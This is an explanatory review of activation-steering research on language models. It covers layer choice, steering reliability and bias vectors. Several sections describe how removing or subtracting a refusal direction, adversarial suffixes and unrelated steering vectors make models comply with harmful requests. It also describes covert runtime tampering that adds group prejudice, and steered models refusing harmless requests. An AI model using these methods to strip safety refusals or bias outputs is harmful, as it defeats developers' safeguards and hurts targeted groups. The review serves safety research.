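In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii and colleagues added a trained vector at one layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and measured how the residual stream changed at each later layer. One layer later, the change was nearly the same for every token, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the average change. It varied more between tokens in higher layers, though the similarity stayed above 0.3, and became more uniform again near the output. The change was also soon almost at right angles to the vectors trained for those higher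 layers, so an early vector doesn't simply pass through the layers and become the later one.

Vectors from every layer except the last produced similar average changes by the end of the model, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75. The change from the last-layer vector had a similarity of only about 0.21 to the others. This fits the finding that the last-layer vector mostly promotes one opening word, while earlier vectors do more. Sinii and colleagues also added the second-to-last layer's vector after the last layer instead of before it. Accuracy fell to roughly what the last-layer vector achieves, so much of the benefit had come from how the last layer processed the vector.

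A vector can be useless if it is added at the wrong layer. Single vectors at layers 22 and 25 of the same model reached average scores of 35.5% and 38.2%, but those at layers 23 and 24 reached only about 21%. Sinii and colleagues traced the low scores to the rescaling step at the start of layer 25.

For mean-difference vectors, the best layers are usually near the middle. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tried every layer in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* and found that layer 13 of 32 worked best in Llama-2-7b-Chat and layer 21 of 40 in Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, with little variation between behaviours. Very early layers may not yet represent an abstract trait, and a vector added very late has few layers left to act on it. The residual stream vector also tends to grow longer with depth, so a steering vector of fixed length makes up a smaller share of it in later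 layers.

### Which tokens receive the vector

Each token has its own residual stream, and only attention moves information between these streams. A vector added to any prompt token but the last therefore affects the answer only if a later attention layer picks it up. Adding it after the last layer does nothing, because no attention follows. A vector added to the last prompt token after the last layer directly changes only the first token of the answer, but this can still matter a great deal, because the model continues from what it has written.

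Researchers differ on which tokens to steer. Tan and colleagues add the vector at the last token, Taimeskhanov and colleagues add it at every token of the prompt, and *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) trains vectors for use on the prompt alone. Adding the vector to each generated token as well probably gives a stronger effect at the same strength, but it leaves no unsteered positions where the model could recover. A strength that works at one position may therefore be too high when the vector is added at all of them.

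### Why subtracting is not the mirror image of adding

Even in the two-word model, adding and subtracting v don't have equal and opposite effects on the probabilities. Each changes the difference between the scores by 2 points, but adding v lowers the probability of "Hello" by 46 percentage points, while subtracting v raises it by only 22, because "Hello" was already the more likely word. With rescaling, even the changes in the score difference are unequal, at −1.26 for adding v and +0.78 for subtracting it.

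The MLPs introduce another asymmetry. Adding a vector can switch on an MLP unit that would otherwise output zero, which sends a new signal to later layers. Subtracting the same vector leaves that unit at zero.

Subtracting a concept's vector also doesn't necessarily produce the opposite concept. For example, a vector for joy may come from subtracting random texts from joyful ones. Its negative then steers the output away from joy, but not necessarily towards sadness. At very large negative strengths, the most likely words are the ones that adding v made least likely, and these could be about anything. Contrasting joyful texts with sad ones gives the negative direction a clearer meaning, but the asymmetries of the softmax and the MLPs remain.

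Adding some vectors even makes the model show less of the trait they detect. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) computed mean-difference vectors for the outputs of individual attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer). One such vector in Qwen 2.5 14B detected wealth-seeking reliably: in 97% of random pairs, the example with the trait pointed further along the vector than the one without it. Yet the model chose wealth-seeking answers less often when the vector was added and more often when it was subtracted.

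Such a reversal is possible because later layers react to their input. If a later layer responds to an added v by contributing −1.5v, the stream ends up with −0.5v, the opposite of what the person steering intended. Torop and colleagues found that after they added one of these vectors, heads in later layers usually registered the concept as less present. They treat this as a symptom of the reversal and don't claim to have explained it.

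Torop and colleagues found reversed vectors in all 15 combinations of three models and five concepts. They picked the three strongest in each combination, so the resulting 45 vectors don't show how common the problem is. A better indication is its effect on inference-time intervention, a well-known method that steers the heads that best detect a concept, all with the same sign. Torop and colleagues flipped the sign wherever the later heads indicated a reversal, and the results improved in 27 of 30 experiments. In one of them, an attempt to make Gemma 3 12B less truthful had raised its truthfulness score from 0.71 to 0.75. With the corrected signs, the score fell to 0.65.

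### How reliable is steering from one prompt to the next?

A vector that works on average can still fail on many individual prompts. Tan and colleagues showed this in 2024 with 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they varied the vector's strength from −1.5 to 1.5, measured the score of the answer with the trait minus the score of the other answer, and fitted a straight line to the results. A positive slope means steering works as intended. In several datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope. If half the slopes are +1 and half are −0.8, the average is still +0.1, so the vector would look modestly successful if only the average were reported.

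Some of the variation came from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues balanced their data so that the answer with the trait was A as often as B. Even so, steering worked better in some datasets when that answer was A and in others when it was B. Balancing kept a preference for one letter out of the vector, but it couldn't make the model equally responsive to both.

Tan and colleagues then tested the vectors with new instructions, in the system message or the user's prompt, that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets that had been easy to steer mostly remained easy to steer, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but the effect was weaker on average. Vectors also carried over somewhat less well when the new instruction had changed the model's normal behaviour. This matters because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it doesn't normally show.

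Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for a cause of unreliable steering in the examples used to build the vectors. They built vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven worked on average but often had the opposite effect on individual questions, and none was clearly best. Steering worked better when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions. For example, the differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) are both close to their average, (1, 0), while (1, 3) and (1, −3) have the same average but are both far from it. In his thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

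One can check this agreement before steering, but other simple checks give conflicting results. Braun found that steering works better when the examples with and without the trait are well separated along the vector. Bas and Novak found no relationship between separation and success across their 50 behaviours (a correlation of −0.05). The results may conflict because the studies measured separation differently. Braun accounted for how widely the examples scatter, whereas Bas and Novak used only the size of the difference between the groups. Two widely scattered groups with a large gap between them can be less well separated than two compact groups with a small gap.

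### Steering compared with a written instruction

A user who only wants different behaviour can prompt the model for it instead of adding a vector. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A typical task is to work references to programming into an answer about baking a cake. Judges score the answer on its use of the concept, its relevance and its fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score reduces it sharply. Scores of 1, 1 and 0.1, for example, have an ordinary average of 0.7 but a harmonic mean of 0.25. Prompting beat every other method, fine-tuning came second, and sparse autoencoder features did poorly.

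Later work has challenged the result for sparse autoencoders more than the one for prompting. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) chose features by their effect on the output, not by the texts that activate them, and nearly tripled their score on the 9-billion-parameter model. Among methods that act on activations, the chosen features scored highest at one layer and reached 91% of the best method's score at another. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) claims in its title that sparse autoencoder features can outperform simple baselines. It tries 20 strengths for each feature and keeps the best one, while prompting has nothing to tune. Steering would gain some advantage if the strength were chosen on the same few instructions used for the final score.

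The kind of behaviour matters at least as much as the method. Bas and Novak compared steering with a one-sentence instruction to the same Llama model, scoring how clearly each answer showed the trait on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
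| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. This fits with how a vector differs from an instruction. If an instruction names Marie Curie, the model can use the name differently at each word, to recall a date at one and a discovery at another, but a vector adds the same numbers at every word.

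Steered answers were also lower in quality than prompted ones, which the near-ties in the first two rows don't show. Relevance averaged 44 with steering, against 79 and 82 for prompting on two models, and coherence averaged 49, against about 88. This loss of quality may also explain some of steering's apparent success at producing misaligned behaviour. Steering scored more than 60 points higher than prompting on hallucination, but a judge may well count an answer that no longer addresses the question as a hallucination.

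Steering can still improve accuracy beyond what a prompt achieves alone. Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, gave three models ten examples in the prompt and then added vectors built from the models' own right and wrong answers. Beyond the gain from the examples, the vectors raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points on questions about social bias and morality, and by 17 on questions about truthfulness and flattery. Without the examples, the same kind of vector helped on all 15 behavioural tasks but brought no consistent gain on three tests of knowledge and reasoning. All of these tasks were multiple-choice, so the results don't show how the vectors would affect the quality of longer text.

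## Why can one direction turn refusal on and off?

Although safety training covers many kinds of harmful request, Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in the residual stream could turn refusal on or off. Adding a vector along this direction made models refuse harmless requests, and projecting the direction out made them answer harmful ones. Later studies mostly confirm that one direction can do this, but they have also found other directions with the same effect, and refusals that the original direction hardly affects.

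### The 2024 finding

Arditi and colleagues computed the refusal direction as a mean-difference vector, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions for each of 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests and normally answered 100 harmless ones. Projecting out the direction nearly eliminated the refusals, and adding the vector made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga with the vector added, Gemma 7B replied that it couldn't provide them because yoga might be dangerous.

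Removing the direction did little damage to general ability. In the largest model of each family, scores on three tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five models. Arditi and colleagues suggest that these scores fell because the test covers topics, such as conspiracy theories and stereotypes, that are close to what models refuse to discuss. Their method needs no examples of harmful answers, so the ability to write them must have stayed in the weights after safety training.

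A further experiment suggests that some text-only jailbreaks work through the same direction. An adversarial suffix is a string, usually meaningless to a reader, that is added to the end of a harmful request to make a model comply. The experiment tested only one such suffix in one model, Qwen 1.8B. The suffix reduced the activations' similarity to the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, whereas random suffixes of the same length left it high. The attention heads that normally contribute most to the direction also shifted their attention from the request to the suffix.

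### What the sign decides

Let m₁ be the average activation for harmful requests and m₀ the average for harmless ones. The vector is r = m₁ − m₀, so at the layer and token where it was computed,

m₀ + r = m₁ and m₁ − r = m₀

Adding r to the activations for an average harmless request makes them resemble those for a harmful one when they reach the later layers, and subtracting it does the reverse. A developer can therefore add r to get more refusals, and an attacker can subtract it to get fewer.

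Arditi and colleagues stopped refusals by projecting out the direction rather than subtracting a fixed vector, so turning refusal off wasn't the exact reverse of turning it on. Subtraction can overshoot on harmless requests, whose activations have a smaller component along the direction. Projecting out can't overshoot because it removes only the component that is there. This may be why it disturbed the models' text prediction less than adding a fixed vector did. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) showed that subtraction can still produce jailbreaks in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families.

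It is less clear what the direction represents. The two groups of examples differ in how harmful the requests are, so the vector might represent harm or danger and cause refusal only indirectly. The reply about yoga would fit that reading, but Arditi and colleagues do not settle the question. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, measured at different tokens. A jailbreak can then suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

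### Other directions with the same effect

An intervention that works is enough to show that one direction can turn refusal on and off. The claim that refusal *is* one direction is much stronger, because it implies that no independent direction has the same effect and that every kind of refusal depends on the same direction.

Wollschläger and colleagues looked for independent directions. They used gradient descent to find vectors that cause refusal when added and stop it when projected out, while leaving answers to harmless requests unchanged. Removing an optimised direction damaged other answers less than removing the mean-difference direction. In Gemma 2 9B, the TruthfulQA score fell from 61.1 to 56.7 with the optimised direction removed, and to 52.8 with the mean-difference direction removed. Across seven models, the loss was about 40% smaller on average with the optimised direction.

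The same approach found whole cones of refusal directions. A cone contains every vector of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero

where the vectors b are at right angles to one another. With two of them, the cone is the quarter of a plane that lies between them. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, and checked each by removing 256 directions sampled from it, one at a time. The least effective samples became much weaker as the number of dimensions grew, especially in small models, so five isn't a count of separate refusal mechanisms.

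Two directions at right angles aren't necessarily independent, because later layers can convert one into the other. Removing an optimised direction at right angles to the mean-difference direction also weakened the mean-difference direction in later layers, and vice versa. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore set a stricter condition, that removing one direction must not change the activations' cosine similarity to the other at any layer. They found several directions that nearly met this condition and still controlled refusal, although each new one was weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together stopped more refusals than removing the mean-difference direction. Removing several mean-difference directions taken from different layers gave no such improvement.

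That contrast is good evidence for more than one mechanism, but all the directions were trained on the same target answers, which the mean-difference direction had helped to generate. An optimised direction might also control refusal even if the model doesn't normally use it. To test this, Wollschläger and colleagues trained adversarial suffixes to suppress one of the independent directions, and 36% of the attempts jailbroke the model. However, the training also rewarded compliance directly, so suppressing that direction may not have caused the jailbreaks.

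### Different kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for reasons other than safety. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed mean-difference vectors for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, questions too incomplete to answer and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these vectors was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles.

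Yet adding almost any of the vectors to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters made them refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The choice of vector mainly changed the wording. A vector from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, while one from safety refusals produced warnings about harm or illegality. The vectors weren't fully interchangeable, since the one from incomplete questions had almost no effect on Qwen-7B. Differences between the vectors are also harder to see when a model refuses nearly everything.

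Removing the directions gave much less uniform results. On a mixed set of harmful requests that the models had refused, removing the direction for one kind of refusal stopped 0 to 14% of refusals in Gemma, 14 to 39% in Llama and 1 to 74% in Qwen. Removing a direction computed from all 11 kinds together stopped 70 to 87% in the three models.

A small calculation shows how adding can be interchangeable when removing is not. Suppose the vector for each kind of refusal is c + sₖ, where c is a shared core and sₖ is specific to kind k. Let all these parts have length one and be at right angles to one another. Any two of the vectors then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, in the middle of the typical range for Gemma. Adding any of them adds the whole core. But if an activation is c + s₂, projecting out the direction of c + s₁ leaves

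(c + s₂) − ½(c + s₁) = ½c + s₂ − ½s₁

Half the core remains, which may be enough to cause a refusal. Projecting out the average of all 11 vectors removes the core entirely and leaves s₂ minus the average of the specific parts.

The sparse autoencoder features in Gemma and Llama fit this explanation, since Joad and colleagues found a small set active across many kinds of refusal and a larger number specific to one or a few. The 2024 study's harmful examples came from four collections, so averaging over them may also have isolated a shared core. Joad and colleagues write that removing a safety direction made safety refusals collapse, so it is harder to explain why their direction from general safety prompts stopped only 2 to 14% of refusals on the mixed set.

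Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared two kinds of refusal using matched prompts to reduce the influence of topic and wording. For example, a model might refuse to give one person's phone number because the person is fictional, and another's because the person is real and the number is private. To each such pair, they added two similar requests that the model should answer. In six models tested on 213 of these four-prompt sets, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar.

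The overlap between the two kinds of refusal was uneven. Classifiers trained to recognise safety refusals from activations were right 80 to 86% of the time on refusals for lack of knowledge. Those trained on refusals for lack of knowledge were right only 58 to 63% of the time on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. Signals specific to each kind became pronounced only in the last layers, where the safety signal favoured words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues conclude that a shared signal first produces the refusal and later layers supply the reason. But the overlap was already uneven in early layers, so the two kinds differ there too.

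Refusals that follow an instruction seem to vary more than those that come from safety training. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) compared steering with one, two, three and five directions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. For safety-trained refusals, one direction worked nearly as well as five, and directions computed in different ways often gave similar control. But removing these directions did little when the prompt told the model to refuse every request. Even with five directions computed specifically for such refusals, Llama kept refusing and Qwen's answers lost coherence. This may be partly because those five were computed from finished answers rather than from requests.

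The 2024 results had already suggested that instructions affect refusal. After Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama-2 7B, attacks succeeded 79.9% of the time without a system prompt but only 22.6% of the time with the model's default one, which includes explicit safety rules. In Qwen 7B, the default prompt made little difference. Further tests suggested that the content of the prompts didn't fully explain the gap between the two models.

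The evidence supports a narrower claim than the 2024 paper's title. In the open models tested so far, one well-chosen direction can turn on or off most refusals that come from safety training, but it doesn't account for every refusal.

### Why would training leave so compact a representation?

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, proposes that the cause is partly the way refusals begin. Many training examples open with the same word, such as the "I" in "I'm sorry". When training makes "I" more likely as the first word, it pushes the last layer's activation in the direction

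u_I − Σ p(w)u_w

where u_w is the row for word w in the final matrix and p(w) is the word's current probability. The term u_I is the same whether the request concerns weapons or fraud. Unless the other term cancels it, training therefore pushes the activations for both requests in much the same direction. More varied openings would spread these pushes over more directions.

The stable rank measures this spread. It is roughly the number of directions that carry comparable weight. For a set of opening words, it equals one divided by the share of the most common word, so it is 1 if every refusal begins with "I" and 16 if there are 16 equally common openings. Labunets subtracted the average harmless activation from the activations for 60 harmful requests in OLMo 2 1B, and found a stable rank of only about 1 to 3.

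Labunets then trained this model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings. When each version refused about 60% of the questions, those trained with more varied openings had a higher stable rank, and removing one direction stopped fewer of their refusals. This is direct evidence that the variety of openings can affect how compact refusal is, though only in one small model that had already learned to refuse. The experiment didn't test removing several directions at once.

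The original safety training may have made refusal compact in this way, but this hasn't been shown for OLMo or any other model. Labunets calculated how further training on refusals would change the finished model's activations, and these changes pointed partly along the refusal direction. That fits the explanation but doesn't show what happened during the original training. Another possible explanation is that the model has only two options, refusing or answering, and a single number can represent that choice whatever the topic. This can't be the whole explanation, because the chemistry experiment kept the same two options and still changed the stable rank.

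Researchers also disagree about how much of the mechanism exists before safety training. The base version of OLMo 2 1B rarely refused, and Labunets found no working refusal direction in it. A direction appeared after the first stage of fine-tuning, and removing it had a larger effect in later versions. But according to Joad and colleagues, Kissane and colleagues reported in 2024 that base models already refuse many requests and that refusal directions from chat models also work in base models. The findings may be compatible, since Labunets computed the direction from a base model that had few refusals to remove, while Kissane and colleagues took theirs from chat models. Safety training may strengthen a distinction between harmful and harmless text that the base model has already learned. If so, repeated openings would explain only part of why refusal is so compact.

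## Can social prejudice be added and subtracted in the same way?

Researchers have built vectors for prejudice about gender, race, religion and age in much the same way as refusal vectors, and these vectors change models' scores on tests of social bias. It is harder to show that they remove prejudice. Whereas a model either refuses or answers, it can avoid a stereotyped answer by contradicting the stereotype or by declining to choose, and some widely used tests reward declining.

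### Which answers the vector compares

A typical test question describes a meeting between a 62-year-old and a 29-year-old and asks which of them forgot about it. The description doesn't include the answer, so naming the older person relies on a stereotype. Researchers can compute a mean-difference vector from copies of such questions, half paired with an unbiased answer and half with the stereotyped one. Adding this vector should make the model less prejudiced, and subtracting it should do the opposite.

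A bias vector depends on which answer is treated as unbiased. *Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering* (Lu and Rimsky, 2024) compared stereotypes with anti-stereotypes, so both answers made a claim about the group. *FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared the stereotyped answer with "not enough information" or a similar option, so its vector also includes the difference between naming someone and declining to name anyone.

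That difference may account for most of the vector. Li and colleagues computed separate vectors for age, religion, race and other categories and found cosine similarities above 0.90 between them, which they interpret as a shared representation of fairness. A shared shift towards declining would also produce high similarities. For example, if each vector were the sum of a common part of length 4 and a category-specific part of length 1, with all these parts at right angles to one another, any two vectors would have a cosine similarity of 16/17, or 0.94.

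### The Llama 2 study

Lu and Rimsky tested how easily steering could bring out prejudice in Llama 2 7B Chat by giving it sentences to complete, such as "The woman worked as a". Without steering, the model gave stereotyped answers about gender and refused the prompts about race and religion. Adding the matching prejudice vector made it refuse the gender prompts as well, and increasing the vector's strength didn't change this.

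All three prejudice vectors had a negative cosine similarity to a refusal vector, so adding them should have moved the activations away from refusal. The refusals therefore probably came from later layers reacting to the added vector, as in the reversals that Torop and colleagues found.

Steering with a prejudice vector produced prejudiced completions only when Lu and Rimsky also steered the model away from refusal. Steering away from refusal without a prejudice vector gave generic answers, so the prejudice vectors had some effect. However, the evidence is a few printed completions, and the ones for the gender vector show no prejudice, since both the woman and the man are doctors. The race vector also brought out prejudice about religion. In the chat model, the gender and race vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, much higher than in the base model. Lu and Rimsky suggest that safety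 training taught the model to group different prejudices together as topics to refuse.

### Eight vectors and three benchmarks

Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on Mistral 7B Instruct in *Shifting Perspectives*. They built eight vectors, each from 300 pairs of answers to questions in BBQ (the Bias Benchmark for QA). They used the first principal component of the differences rather than their average. This component is the unit vector w that maximises ‖Xw‖², where each row of X is the difference for one pair. They also chose the layers and strengths on BBQ, using separate questions for the final test.

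The three bias benchmarks measure different things:

- BBQ contains multiple-choice questions about two people from different groups. In half of them the text is ambiguous and "unknown" is correct. In the other half it gives the answer.
- CLEAR-Bias combines multiple-choice questions and sentence completions with known jailbreak techniques. The score is the share of answers that are not stereotyped.
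- StereoSet compares how likely the model finds stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and unrelated text. The score rises when the model prefers meaningful text but favours neither the stereotype nor its opposite.

The average gains were 12.8 percentage points on BBQ, 8.3 on CLEAR-Bias and 1 on StereoSet. The table averages the published results over the categories in each benchmark and adds MMLU, a test of general knowledge:

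| Benchmark | No treatment | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 52.1 | 61.1 | 58.4 | 65.0 |
| CLEAR-Bias | 68.5 | 73.7 | 70.7 | 76.8 |
| StereoSet | 70.6 | 67.3 | 79.4 | 71.6 |
| MMLU | 50.7 | 34.4 | 27.3 | 46.8 |

Steering did the least damage to general knowledge, and its average score beat prompting's on all three bias benchmarks. On BBQ's religion questions, however, prompting scored 65.7% and steering 58.0%, although the abstract claims an improvement over prompting in every case.

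The vectors transfer to other questions about stereotypes, but the gains shrink as the test becomes less like the data used to build the vectors. CLEAR-Bias partly shares BBQ's multiple-choice format, whereas StereoSet compares the probabilities the model assigns to sentences instead of asking it questions. The average gain of one point on StereoSet combines gains of 4.3 points for gender and 3.0 for race with a loss of 4.1 for religion. Fine-tuning on the same BBQ data gained 8.8 points on StereoSet, so the data contained something useful for this test that the vectors largely missed.

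### Less prejudice, or more "unknown"?

StereoSet also gives the model no way to decline, which suggests another explanation for the uneven gains. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, accuracy is the share of "unknown" answers, as *BharatBBQ* (2025), an Indian version of the benchmark, explains. A vector that makes the model choose "unknown" more often raises accuracy even if the model's preference between the two groups stays the same.

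BBQ's bias score has the same problem. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) rewrites the score for ambiguous questions as

score = c × (2p − 1)

where c is the share of questions on which the model names a group, and p is the share of those answers that match the stereotype. Suppose a model names a group on 60% of questions and follows the stereotype in 70% of those answers. Its score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If steering reduces c to 20% and leaves p at 70%, the score falls to 0.08. Two thirds of the measured bias has gone, but the model favours the stereotype as strongly as before whenever it does choose.

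Siddique and colleagues report a single BBQ accuracy for ambiguous and unambiguous questions combined. If their test set was split evenly between the two, a rise of 25.6 points on the ambiguous questions alone would produce the whole gain of 12.8 points. Their printed example is an ambiguous question about which of two men was driving a speeding car. Without steering, the model named one of them; with steering, it chose "Can't answer".

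FairSteer provides more evidence because Li and colleagues tested it with and without a safeguard against too much steering. A linear classifier reads the activation of the last prompt token at a middle layer and estimates whether the model is about to give a stereotyped answer. The program adds the vector only if the classifier predicts that it will. Li and colleagues then removed the classifier and steered on every question. Three of their six models show the effect on BBQ:

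| Model | Steering | Accuracy (%) | Bias score, ambiguous questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | None | 71.0 | 13.6 |
| | Always | 62.2 | 0.7 |
| | When detected | 90.2 | 1.5 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 62.2 | 10.3 |
| | Always | 59.8 | 2.3 |
| | When detected | 73.4 | 3.8 |
| Llama2-13B | None | 48.6 | 5.9 |
| | Always | 52.8 | 0.1 |
| | When detected | 74.0 | −0.8 |

In Llama3-8B, constant steering reduced the bias score to nearly zero but lowered accuracy by 9 points. The model probably also began to answer "unknown" when the text gave the answer, since extra "unknown" answers can't lower accuracy on ambiguous questions, where they are correct. However, Li and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for the questions that the text answers.

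With the classifier, accuracy rose by 11 to 25 points across the six models. Some of this gain may have occurred because the classifier was apparently trained on most of the test questions. Li and colleagues trained it on four fifths of a dataset that included 58,492 BBQ examples, and their BBQ test had the same number of questions.

On CrowS-Pairs, which measures whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a less stereotyped one, FairSteer lowered the stereotype score by only 0.4 to 1.5 points, from starting values of about 68 to 71. The gain on StereoSet was similarly small, and neither test let the model choose "unknown". FairSteer's classifier was trained on multiple-choice questions, so it may also have rarely triggered steering on CrowS-Pairs.

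Free text gives somewhat better evidence of a real change. When steered models continued prejudiced passages, GPT-4 judged the continuations less stereotyped for all six models, by 0.2 to 6.1 points on a scale of about 100. But in one printed example, the steered model replies that it can't condone hateful language. That is less prejudiced than the unsteered continuation, but it is also close to a refusal. Such answers can count in a method's favour on BBQ too, because *DeFrame* (2026) scores refusals as "unknown".

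So far, the evidence that these vectors make models decline to answer more often is much stronger than the evidence that they change which group a model favours. Declining more often is an improvement when nothing in the text supports an answer, but it helps less when the model has to choose, for example when it ranks job applicants. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports accuracy separately for ambiguous and unambiguous questions, which would expose a method that only forces the answer "unknown". To tell whether the model's preference had changed, we would also need p, the share of stereotyped answers among those that name a group.

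### A direction for gender itself

Another approach is to look for the concept on which a prejudice depends. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, asked eight models to state the gender suggested by a sentence and measured

s = P(female words) − P(male words)

for the next word. They used s to sort the sentences into female, male and neutral groups, so nobody had to label them. They then subtracted the average neutral activation from the others, averaged each gendered group with more weight on sentences where s was further from zero, and took the difference between the two averages after rescaling each to length one.

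Some sentences lean female and others male, so Cyberey and colleagues projected out the gender direction instead of adding a constant vector. Their bias score, the root mean square of s, fell from 0.49–0.65 to 0.02–0.37. Their vectors outperformed ordinary mean-difference vectors in six models, matched them in one and did slightly worse in one.

These scores reflect both prejudice and the correct reading of gender stated in the text. About half the sentences had their explicitly gendered words replaced with neutral ones, but many of the rest still stated the person's gender. A model that reads "she" and correctly answers "female" therefore gets a higher bias score, and a score of zero would mean that the model no longer distinguished between the genders even when the text stated the person's gender.

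Tests on other tasks come closer to measuring stereotypes, though Cyberey and colleagues report them only for Qwen-1.8B. In one, the model chose a pronoun for a sentence about, say, a surgeon. The projection onto the gender direction tracked the model's bias well (a correlation of 0.82), but nearly all the activations were shifted towards the female side, so projecting out the direction corrected male bias too little. Subtracting the average activation for the new task largely fixed this. In another test, the model named jobs for people with typically male or female first names. After a similar correction, the gap between the two groups narrowed for most of the job titles where it had been widest, such as "software engineer" and "nurse". Cyberey and colleagues note that a single axis from feminine to masculine leaves out non-binary identities and can miss prejudice against people who belong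 to several groups at once.

### Adding prejudice on purpose

The same kind of vector can make a model more prejudiced, a misuse that Siddique and colleagues warn about. *Noise Out, Bias In* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this in LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model, which writes by filling in masked words over many passes. On ambiguous BBQ questions, the attack raised the model's preference for the targeted group over the other group in the question from 1.8 to 16.7 percentage points. The preference rose much less in Dream-7B, another diffusion model, from 3.3 to 7.5 points.

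The attacker needs control over part of the software that runs the model, but doesn't have to change its weights or prompts, so inspecting the model file wouldn't reveal the attack. Hashmi and colleagues recommend testing the running system with a fixed set of ambiguous questions. The answers can show signs of tampering even if the tester doesn't know which group is the target. In LLaDA, the share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.3% to 48.1%, and the share of invalid outputs rose from zero to 7.8%. Hashmi and colleagues also ran the method in reverse as a defence, which reduced the preference from 1.8 points to 0.2. Because the initial preference was so small, this doesn't show that the defence could remove a strong prejudice.

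## Does steering for a harmless purpose weaken safety training?

Steering a model for a harmless purpose can make it comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. In tests on open models, the share of harmful requests answered rose by between zero and almost 40 percentage points, although some vectors made the models refuse more often. Jailbreaks also tend to work better on a steered model. Some of the vectors partly oppose the refusal direction, which explains part of the loss of refusals, but random vectors that barely overlap with that direction can weaken refusal too.

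### Random vectors and harmless concepts

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) steered models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families with vectors unrelated to safety. Some vectors pointed in random directions, and others were sparse autoencoder features of Llama 3.1 8B with labels such as "brand identity". They then tested the steered models on JailbreakBench, a standard set of 100 harmful requests in ten categories. The models complied with none of these requests when they were not steered.

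Random vectors raised harmful compliance to between 1 and 13%, depending on the model and the request. The first preprint of *The Rogue Scalpel* reported 2 to 27% and ranked interpretable features as more harmful than random directions. The abstract of the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, calls the two comparable. The revised paper has some evidence for each view. When 1,000 vectors of each kind were tested on a single request, features produced harmful compliance 1 to 4 percentage points more often than random vectors. Over all 100 requests, both kinds averaged 4.6% on Llama 3.1 8B. However, the second test added the features at a later layer than the random vectors, and random vectors had less effect at later layers, so the equal averages may hide a small difference.

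The vectors behind the 4.6% average differ widely in their effect. Of 1,000 features, 817 made the model comply with at least one request and 353 with at least five (the first version reported 668 for the latter). The most effective feature succeeded on 35 requests, and 183 features never succeeded. If every feature had had the same chance on a given request, fewer than 1% would have failed on all 100. The successes are therefore concentrated in certain features, but the labels don't indicate which ones. Features for verbs expressing possibility and for "providing a list of options" were among the most effective.

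Korznikov and colleagues stress that a feature that makes a model comply with one harmful request usually fails on another. A developer therefore can't show that a vector is safe by testing it on a handful of harmful prompts. Compliance also varied by type of request, with random vectors making Llama comply with 13% of requests about fraud and deception but only 0.1% of those for sexual content.

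The 0% baseline rests on one answer per request, because the models always chose the most likely next word. The steered model gave 1,000 answers to each request, one for each vector. An unsteered model might also comply occasionally if it sampled its words and had 1,000 attempts, so 0% may be too low a baseline. Comparing steering with this kind of sampling would show how much of the 4.6% comes from the vectors.

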